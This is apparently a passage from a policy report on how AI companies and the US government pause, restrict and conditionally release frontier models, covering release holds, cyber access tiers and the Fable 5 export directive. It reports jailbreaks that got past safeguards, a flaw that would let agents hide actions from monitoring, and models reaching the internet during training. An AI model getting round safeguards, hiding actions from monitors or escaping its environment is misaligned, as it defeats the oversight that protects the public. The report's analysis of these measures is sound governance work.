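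The delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei said Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic did not say how much progress would be enough. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has begun using tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also reported fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei presented the measures as voluntary steps towards legislation he was proposing, not as requirements of Anthropic's own policy.

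Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because it found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause will end when the classifiers improve, but Amodei did not say how long it would last, and Anthropic does not appear to have published the threshold the classifiers must meet. Eadicicco pointed out that the company had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its top Mythos and Fable lines, so it is unclear which launches were delayed.

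Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls. Amodei did not give the dates or cite a published trigger.

OpenAI said it had similarly paused a model's internal deployment after problems emerged, then restored limited access once it had tested changes. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the company said deployment reveals behaviour that earlier tests miss. Limited use therefore produces evidence about a model as well as restricting access to it, as long as the company can stop that use quickly.

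When Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait two weeks before using that model in capability research, the work meant to make later models more powerful. The wait is an experiment, and the company may lengthen it. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that once Anthropic has cleared a model for internal use, staff can use it during the wait for work on security, alignment and safety. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei described the wait as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

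The table summarizes the ten measures. "Published trigger" means the company had announced in advance a specific result or event that would lead to the hold.

| Measure | Standard or event | Published trigger? | What the company held | Length | Exit criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Wish for more safety tests | No | Release of weights | A few weeks | Completion of further tests |
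| OpenAI's Astra restrictions, August 2026 | Possible "Critical" cyber ability | Yes | Internal work below the new security bar, and release | 25 days until OpenAI judged it ready for release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning pause, August 2026 | Hugging Face breach | Only a general commitment | Training of models meant for deployment | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | New security requirements and more evidence of alignment |
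| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | Model reached the internet | Not for the wider pause | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Repairs, attack tests, better monitoring and shutdown |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal bar on scope and honest reporting | None known | Release | No new date | Not stated |
| Meta's Muse model, 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Not known | Release | Not known | Not known |
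| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Higher internal standard for training | None known | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress, in January at the earliest |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases | Misuse classifiers below internal standard | None known | General release of new frontier models | Open | Better classifiers |
| Anthropic's internal deployment delay | Need for more tests and controls | None known | Full internal use of one model | Not stated | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls |
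| Anthropic's 14-day wait | End of training for a model that advances the frontier | Yes, as a trial | Use in capability research | 14 days | The date |

### Ending on a condition or on a date

Most of these holds end when the company has fixed something, but the 14-day wait ends on a set date. A hold that depends on a fix ties the delay to the danger, lets a company with a quick repair resume quickly, and gives the company a reason to work on the repair. Johnson reported that Amodei prefers rules that block training until safeguards are ready over limits on computing power, partly because such rules encourage companies to build safer technology.

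The condition is weak because "better classifiers" could mean a small improvement or a large one, and the company that decides whether it has met the condition is losing money while it waits. A numerical condition, such as 300 hours of outside attacks without a repeatable success, would leave the company less room for interpretation.

A fixed wait leaves almost no room for dispute, because anyone who knows when training ended can count 14 days, and nobody has to agree on whether the model is safe. The wait also gives researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. But nothing requires them to study it, and the wait ends on the same day even if the model worries them. Two weeks is longer than the 11 days OpenAI needed for its September repairs, but much shorter than the 11 weeks of METR's review of AI research at Anthropic.

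A 14-day wait also sets the company's research back by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make them 25 percent faster, the work they do in 14 days with the old one would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so they lose 2.8 days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose 7 days.

| How much faster research goes with the new model | Progress lost to a 14-day wait | Progress lost to a 75-day wait |
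|---|---|---|
| 25% faster | 2.8 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 37.5 days |
| Five times as fast | 11.2 days | 60 days |

(The longer wait is the midpoint of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.) A fixed wait therefore has the smallest downside when a new model is only slightly better than the last, and the largest when it is a big jump. This is useful because researchers most need time to catch up after a big jump.

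The date still depends on which models Anthropic decides advance the frontier. Time is counted from the end of training, but developers save working copies of a model before then, and it is unclear whether researchers may use those copies to improve future models. The exemption for safety work also needs a boundary, because some projects could be classified as either safety or capabilities work. For example, a better method for catching a model that cheats in training could make the model both safer and more capable.

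A developer can combine the two designs by holding a model until a minimum period has passed and a condition has been met. Anthropic's pretraining delay combines them in roughly this way, with the run starting in January at the earliest, and later if the company is dissatisfied. The minimum period guarantees time for testing, and the condition keeps the hold in place if the tests go badly. This should also put less pressure on testers than a drug regulator's deadline does, because nobody has to approve the model when the minimum period ends. That advantage would be lost if the company announced a launch for the day after the period ends.

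### Did the companies follow release rules?

Only the restrictions on Astra were based on a danger threshold that the company had published beforehand. Anthropic's 14-day wait is also a rule, but it is new and applies to every frontier-advancing model regardless of test results.

Five of the other measures look like judgements made at the time: the open-weight delay, OpenAI's two training pauses, and Anthropic's delays to pretraining and internal deployment. The decisions to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra and to pause Anthropic's general releases are less clear, because each company compared its test results with an internal bar. If a company set its bar before seeing the results, it was following a private release rule, but outsiders can't distinguish that from a judgement made at the time. Too little is known about Meta's delay to classify it.

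This count could support scepticism about release rules, because companies accepted most of these delays, some of them expensive, without a published rule that forced them to. OpenAI also used its judgement to respond to an event that its framework did not cover. The framework's cyber threshold concerns what a model can do, while the September pause began because a training environment had leaked. If OpenAI had waited for a capability threshold, it might have continued training in that environment.

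But the list contains only the delays that companies announced. Outsiders don't know how often companies went ahead with a model despite poor results on an internal test, so the ten cases cannot show how reliably companies act without a rule. The two training pauses also followed escapes that were embarrassing and, in the Hugging Face case, harmed another company. Stopping because of a worrying test result is harder when nothing has gone wrong yet, which is when a rule is most useful.

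It is also unclear whether the framework caused the restriction in the Astra case. OpenAI restricted the model less than a month after disclosing its role in the Hugging Face breach, when it had strong reasons to be careful with anything related to hacking, and it might have done the same without the framework. The framework did let outsiders know in advance what level of ability should cause a hold, so they could have objected if OpenAI had announced the result and done nothing.

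Anthropic's largest promise has no specific trigger. Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The blogger thezvi objected that Amodei does not explain how the company would find out it was wrong. Most safety standards have the opposite problem, since they include a test but no consequence for failing it.

### What could outsiders verify?

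Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI's open-weight model was not available to download in July 2025 and that GPT-6.1 Astra did not launch on the day of the announcement. They did not know whether safety was the real reason for either delay, or whether the models would have been ready on time anyway.

Training pauses are much harder to check. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. Outsiders learned the date training resumed after the September pause three weeks later, from the company's own account. The embedded evaluators from METR and Redwood Research had finished their pilot before the September escape, so the pilot did not cover the repairs that ended the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that one flaw the evaluators had found would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions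 from monitoring.

Some independent evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it searched hard for weaknesses. Its agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. After OpenAI reported the flaw, Brotli's maintainers released updated versions and published a record of it. This evidence does not show which training runs stopped, or for how long.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, raised the same problem about Anthropic. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when pretraining starts. The post also noted that Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when its newest products had already shipped. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reportedly held Mythos back for about four months with far less publicity.

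Even so, Tech Trenches believed that the delay had happened. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and a company that makes a false statement in a prospectus risks legal action. Securities law therefore gave the public somewhat better evidence of the delay than any AI safety rule did, though that evidence does not show whether the extra weeks made the model safer.

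The 14-day wait should be easier to check than the other internal measures, if Anthropic allows it. The six METR employees who now work inside the company could compare the date training ended with records of who used the model and for what. A technical block on using the new model for capability research would be stronger, because staff would have to remove it before breaking the rule, and the system could record the removal.

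## How does conditional access work?

Conditional access is an option between withholding a model and releasing it generally. The developer lets certain people use the model for certain purposes, and can withdraw that access. Developers use it mainly for cybersecurity and biology, where someone repairing a weakness and someone exploiting it may make the same request, so a filter that looks only at the request can't tell them apart. The developer therefore checks who is asking, limits what they can do and keeps a record of their use.

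### The instruments

An identity check makes it harder for attackers to use a model anonymously, or to return under a new name after losing an account. Individuals who apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. The check fails if an attacker has genuine documents or takes over an approved account. To prevent takeovers, OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical security key, which holds a secret that nobody can copy to another device. Checks can also fail through error. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to reapply.

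Developers also ask applicants about their purpose, because a real name doesn't show what someone intends. A security tester and a criminal do much the same things to a computer network, and the main difference is whether the owner has agreed. Anthropic asks companies' red teams, the staff who attack their employer's systems to find weaknesses, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also asks for evidence of the team's experience, such as published research, but it relies largely on the applicant's word that the tests are approved.

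Suppose 10,000 people apply for access to a model, 20 of them are attackers, and the check on applicants catches 90 percent of the attackers but wrongly rejects 5 percent of everyone else. It stops 18 attackers and lets two in. It also turns away 499 honest applicants, about 28 for each attacker stopped. OpenAI accepts in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks will not prevent all misuse, and it relies on them only in combination with other safeguards.

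A developer that uses a list of approved organisations starts with no users and adds those it trusts. This keeps the group small enough to supervise and favours organisations with a reputation to lose. But a large organisation has thousands of employees, and any of them could misuse the model or lose a password. Anthropic therefore caps the number of users per organisation in its two most permissive tiers. An organisation that exceeds its cap loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

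A developer can also put different safeguards on the same underlying model. The public version has classifiers that intercept risky requests, and approved users get a version with some of these classifiers relaxed or switched off. Most people can then use the model for ordinary work without access to its most dangerous abilities. However, the model still has those abilities, so anyone who gets past the classifiers can use them.

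Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict approved users to internal work by default, which keeps others from using the model through them. A stricter limit gives customers the model's results without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access and can steer the model. Customers of the company's code scanner, Claude Security, instead receive a list of weaknesses and suggested repairs. This lowers the risk but does not remove it, because an attacker can also use a description of a weakness, and someone might submit another company's code.

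Logging helps a developer notice misuse that no single request reveals. A reviewer with all the records might have connected the accounts that testers used to get past the fictional Heron's classifier. By default, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models, its most capable group, for 30 days. It also logs every time a person looks at the data. Logging fails if the review comes after the damage, or if there are no records to review. Some customers using these models are exempt from retention. Anthropic is building a system that would monitor their traffic automatically while the records stay in the customers' own storage.

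A company can partly undo a bad approval by revoking access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's individual members can lose their approval by switching off the required account security. But a company can revoke access only after noticing a problem, and it can't take back attack code that a user has already saved.

### Anthropic's closed list becomes three tiers

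Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, initially gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic believed the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It selected members mostly for the importance of their software, but people who maintain open-source projects could apply through a separate program.

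Members could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, including by simulating attacks. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to the public. It said it would offer models of this class more widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, but it set no measurable standard for those safeguards.

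In early June, Anthropic expanded the program from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user received a notice. Claude Mythos 5, the version for Glasswing members, had the cyber safeguards lifted. The company also planned to give a few biology researchers a version with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones.

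The main evidence for the public release was that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thought that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

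Amazon soon reported a way around the safeguards. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* reports that Anthropic trained a classifier that should catch 99 percent of such attempts, but warned that it might flag more harmless requests during routine coding. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after a US government restriction interrupted access to both versions.

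On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the single list with three tiers and began moving Glasswing members into the most permissive one. These were the terms in early December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, and a description of the security work | Proof of testing experience, plus a statement that the organisation has controls such as staff background checks | Authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that the Red Team tier blocks |
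| What they may do | Respond to incidents, analyse malware and confirm weaknesses | Carry out authorised attacks and write attack tools | Carry out authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None, because Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government |

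Every tier forbids certain activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. The tiers relax only the cyber safeguards, so an approved security tester still can't do restricted biology work.

All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, the current version. An independent researcher with a paid subscription can therefore apply to use it, although with more safeguards than a red team gets. In April, only about 50 organisations could use a less capable predecessor. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly, and it does not appear to have published what would change this.

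The public version has also become less restrictive. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cyber blocks fell by about 60 percent and biology blocks by about 40 percent. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocks doesn't show this, because a weaker classifier would also block fewer requests. The company needs better classifiers before it can end its November pause on releasing new frontier models to the public.

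### OpenAI's tiers and Google's restricted launch

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April, it added tiers for people who did more to prove that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers.

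Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that a repair works. To use it, individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan and own a suitable security key. They also go through a government ID check and the kind of identity check banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Daybreak Red is for advanced security testing and accepts only organisations, with a few exceptions for individuals.

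OpenAI may ask applicants about their security skills, the work they plan to do and their organisation. It also considers how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. These criteria are less specific than Anthropic's, which name particular certificates, so rejected applicants may find it harder to tell what they lacked. Buying an OpenAI product does not guarantee approval.

A member's tier determines how often a model refuses cyber requests. On 30 November the main limits were:

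| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval for this model |

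After the August hold on Astra, OpenAI limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reported that they included the US government and others who protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". It gave no figure for this condition, so outsiders can't check whether it has been met.

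By the end of November, OpenAI had only partly carried out the plan. Blue members could get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra if they belonged to an organisation with Red approval, but members who had joined as individuals still had the standard safeguards. In mid-November OpenAI said it was working on extending the change to them. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval in every case.

Google released less information about its terms of access. On 30 September it withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public "for now", according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It is unclear what evidence Google required from the users it admitted, what those users could do, what would widen access, or whether Google had lifted the restriction by December.

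### What a restricted drug shows about benefits and burdens

American drug regulators have much longer experience with conditional access. A 2007 law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) for a drug with serious risks. The strictest kind allows only certified pharmacies to dispense the drug, often only to registered patients who have had a particular test.

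Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, was under such conditions until 2025. It can help patients when other drugs have failed, but in a small share of them it destroys the white blood cells that fight infection. From its American launch in 1990, pharmacies could supply it only to patients with a recent blood test. At first patients needed a test every week for as long as they took the drug, but the FDA later allowed long-term users to test less often. Manufacturers ran the early registries, and a single REMS replaced them in 2015.

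In 1998 Gilbert Honigfeld and colleagues published results for the 99,502 patients in the registry's first five years. Of these patients, 382 developed the blood disorder and 12 died. Rates from before the registry predicted up to 995 cases and 149 deaths, so the scheme may have prevented as many as 137 deaths. The true figure could be lower, because the study had no control group and doctors had also become better at treating the disorder.

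The burdens were also large. Standard drugs fail for roughly 30 percent of people with schizophrenia, but a 2016 study by Mark Olfson and colleagues found that clozapine was given to only about 5 percent of people treated for schizophrenia under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. The blood tests, the drug's other side effects and doctors' lack of experience with it were probably among the reasons. Use also varied widely between states under the same federal rules, so the rules cannot explain all of the shortfall.

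In November 2021 the REMS for clozapine moved to a new computer system, and many pharmacists and doctors could not complete the required steps. Stopping clozapine suddenly is dangerous, so the FDA temporarily let pharmacists dispense it without the system's authorisation. AI companies face a similar problem when a fault locks a security team out of a model during an attack.

In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the requirement was no longer necessary. The agency stopped enforcing the 35-year-old requirement in February 2025 and removed it that June, though it still recommended blood tests. The law requires manufacturers to assess each REMS after 18 months, three years and seven years, but the assessments don't oblige the FDA to end a program. Review dates therefore help only if someone has decided what result would justify lifting the restriction.

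Clozapine's blood-test requirement is better evidence about the burdens of conditional access to AI than about its security, because patients generally want the test to protect them, whereas an attacker wants to defeat an identity check. The benefits of the AI schemes are also much harder to measure than those of clozapine monitoring, because nobody appears to have published figures for the cyberattacks that conditional access has prevented.

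### Who gets left out, and for how long?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that selective access gives AI companies considerable power over the security industry, because they help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Several of Glasswing's launch partners, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and early access gave them an advantage over smaller rivals.

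Starting with large organisations made sense because a fix to a widely used operating system or browser protects people who have no access to the model. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them publicly. The same reasoning supports giving early access to anyone who maintains important software, but many maintainers are volunteers who don't work for large companies.

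Everyone else had to wait for a public version, which disappointed many defenders. Protos reported in *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* that users complained Fable 5 refused to check the security of cryptocurrency software. One security expert said it "changes nothing for your average security person". According to Anthropic's figures, the safeguards interrupted fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Both accounts can be accurate. If 2 percent of all sessions involved security work and the safeguards interrupted all of them, the overall rate would be only 2 percent, but the model would be useless to defenders.

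Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many cyber defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models, including OpenAI's.

Anthropic has since removed some of the barriers. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation can get Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work and public information about its services. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (the units of text a model reads), compared with $25 for Mythos Preview after the initial credits, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But testers who work alone can't apply for Red Team Access, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every country.

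The fear that restrictions will become permanent has not come true for Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Restrictions could also end too early. Chris Boehm, an executive at the security firm Zero Networks, thought the release was partly a competitive move but welcomed it because a capability limited to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry".

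If a company set exit criteria that outsiders could check, like the figures Heron's developer set, excluded defenders could see how far away general release was, and critics could object if the company released the model before meeting them. Outsiders can't check whether a company has reached "the right calibration".

### Leaks and open weights

Conditional access works only while the model stays on servers the developer controls. An approved user of a hosted model can leak its answers or a password, but not the model itself. LLaMA leaked because Meta had given approved researchers the weights. Rivals can also use a hosted model's answers to help train a similar model, which is why Fable 5 has a classifier to detect that kind of copying.

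A developer that releases a model's weights openly gives up all of these controls. It cannot log what people do with their own copies or revoke their access. *Beyond the Binary*, a proposal by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025, republished February 2026), points out that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken an open model's safeguards when they train it further. Licences offer limited protection, since people in China allegedly used Meta's open models for military purposes that the terms prohibited.

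Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, making a model more open only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. They want to replace the current situation, in which one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but think waiting for it would be a mistake because a release is irreversible.

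Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restricting open models can move the danger elsewhere. Most countries can't train a frontier model, and only 30 have public cloud regions with specialised AI chips. Open models let people in the other countries adapt AI to their own needs on ordinary hardware. If they lose this option and get no supervised alternative, Gomes expects them to turn to unofficial tools, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or use providers outside Western regulation. In each case, regulators would probably see less of what people were doing.

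His evidence for this displacement is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips, and 69 percent of organisations in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. People evade restrictions on chips and workplace software, but these cases don't show how many would evade a restriction on model weights, or how much harm would follow.

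Gomes points out that extra training can remove a hosted model's safeguards too. In a 2024 study, researchers removed the safeguards from an OpenAI model through the company's own training service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. Hosting therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but OpenAI could still close the researchers' accounts or change the service, whereas nobody can repair every downloaded copy of a model.

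As an alternative, Gomes proposes safeguards in the hardware, such as chips that can prove which model they are running and limits on computing power for unverified work. If these existed everywhere, regulators could supervise open models after release. He acknowledges that older chips would be difficult to deal with because they lack such controls and will remain in use for years.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Gomes objects to restrictions "without governed alternatives", and cheap hosted access with logging could be such an alternative. Their recommendations for a particular model should depend on what people can already download. If an equally capable open model exists, withholding another does little for safety and can greatly disadvantage users in poorer countries. If the new model is far ahead, a restriction gives defenders time. The research group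 Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, so defenders would have roughly that long to repair their systems before attackers could download a similar model.

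## What happened when the US government restricted access to models?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of a third, without a published standard for either decision. Many AI safety standards have the opposite problem of specifying a test but no consequence for failing it.

### The executive order of 2 June

At the start of that month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3, which covers releases, gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarks measure how good AI models are at hacking and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security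 Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and protects secret government systems, decides which models qualify.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access

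The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage may last, so a public launch could come much later. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* noted that the order gives no criteria for choosing the partners. The order also doesn't say what should happen if the government finds something alarming while testing the model, or whether the model could still be released.

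Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. The clause limits only what agencies can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department already had power over exports. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system anyway unless an existing statute or a new act of Congress authorised it.

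Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court, which is routine for executive orders. A developer therefore can't sue under the order if the government keeps a model for 40 days instead of 30.

The final order was milder than its drafts. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, and a later one gave the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could carry out the review while preparing for a launch. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) also quoted him as saying that the framework was for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not minor updates. The order does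 not include that limit, so whether minor updates are excluded depends on where the NSA sets its threshold.

The order doesn't penalize companies that stay out of the framework. But lawyers at the firm Skadden warned that these companies might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

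### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. US government staff helped test the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version, in the weeks before the launch.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive ordered the company to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive cited national security authorities but did not explain the specific concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls of this kind and said a US official had confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department.

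The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The directive applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched off both models for all customers because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking customers' locations would not have been enough, since many foreign nationals live in the United States and many Americans live abroad. An imperfect check would also have broken the rule. If a million foreign nationals had tried to use the models, a check that caught 99 percent of them would still have let in 10,000. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

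Export law explains the focus on nationality better than the Amazon bypass method does, since an American criminal could have used that method as easily as a foreign spy. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* describes wider concern in Washington that military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models. A nationality rule fits that concern somewhat better, although a capable intelligence service could probably obtain an American's account.

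#### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic complied but called the directive a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that a standard of recalling models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

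Anthropic published more evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In its tests, weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration code. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. It concluded that the Amazon method had got through only requests in this safety margin.

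Anthropic ran these tests on its own product while it was losing business. It also reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the directive singled out Fable 5 for something that models still on sale could also do.

However, the comparison doesn't fully address the government's worry. It shows that the known bypass gave an attacker little new help, but not that a variation would have been equally harmless. Fable 5 had the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 behind its classifiers, and the UK AI Security Institute had already made some progress towards a universal jailbreak. Officials who heard about the Amazon report in its first days may not have known how much the method could unlock.

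### How the controls ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organisations. It came back before the other version, even though the reported bypass concerned the other version's safeguards. This order makes more sense if the aim was to control who had access, because the government can vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

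The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the Amazon method. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting the models no longer required a licence, and that Anthropic had agreed to three things:

- to look for security risks in the models and deal with them
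- to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to tell the government about malicious activity

None of the terms sets a standard for how well the safeguards must work. The second also goes beyond the dispute by covering models that did not yet exist. Anthropic's own list of commitments was more specific. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards, with its staff working alongside the government's testers. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide computing power for government research.

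Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, although an order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any preclearance requirement. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The dispute showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon method would have scored low on the first criterion because weaker models could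 do the same work. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures immediately. But the June proposal did not set a score at which a developer should withdraw a model or a government should step in, so it would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at its launch on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. After OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities, officials asked it to start with a small group, and it agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

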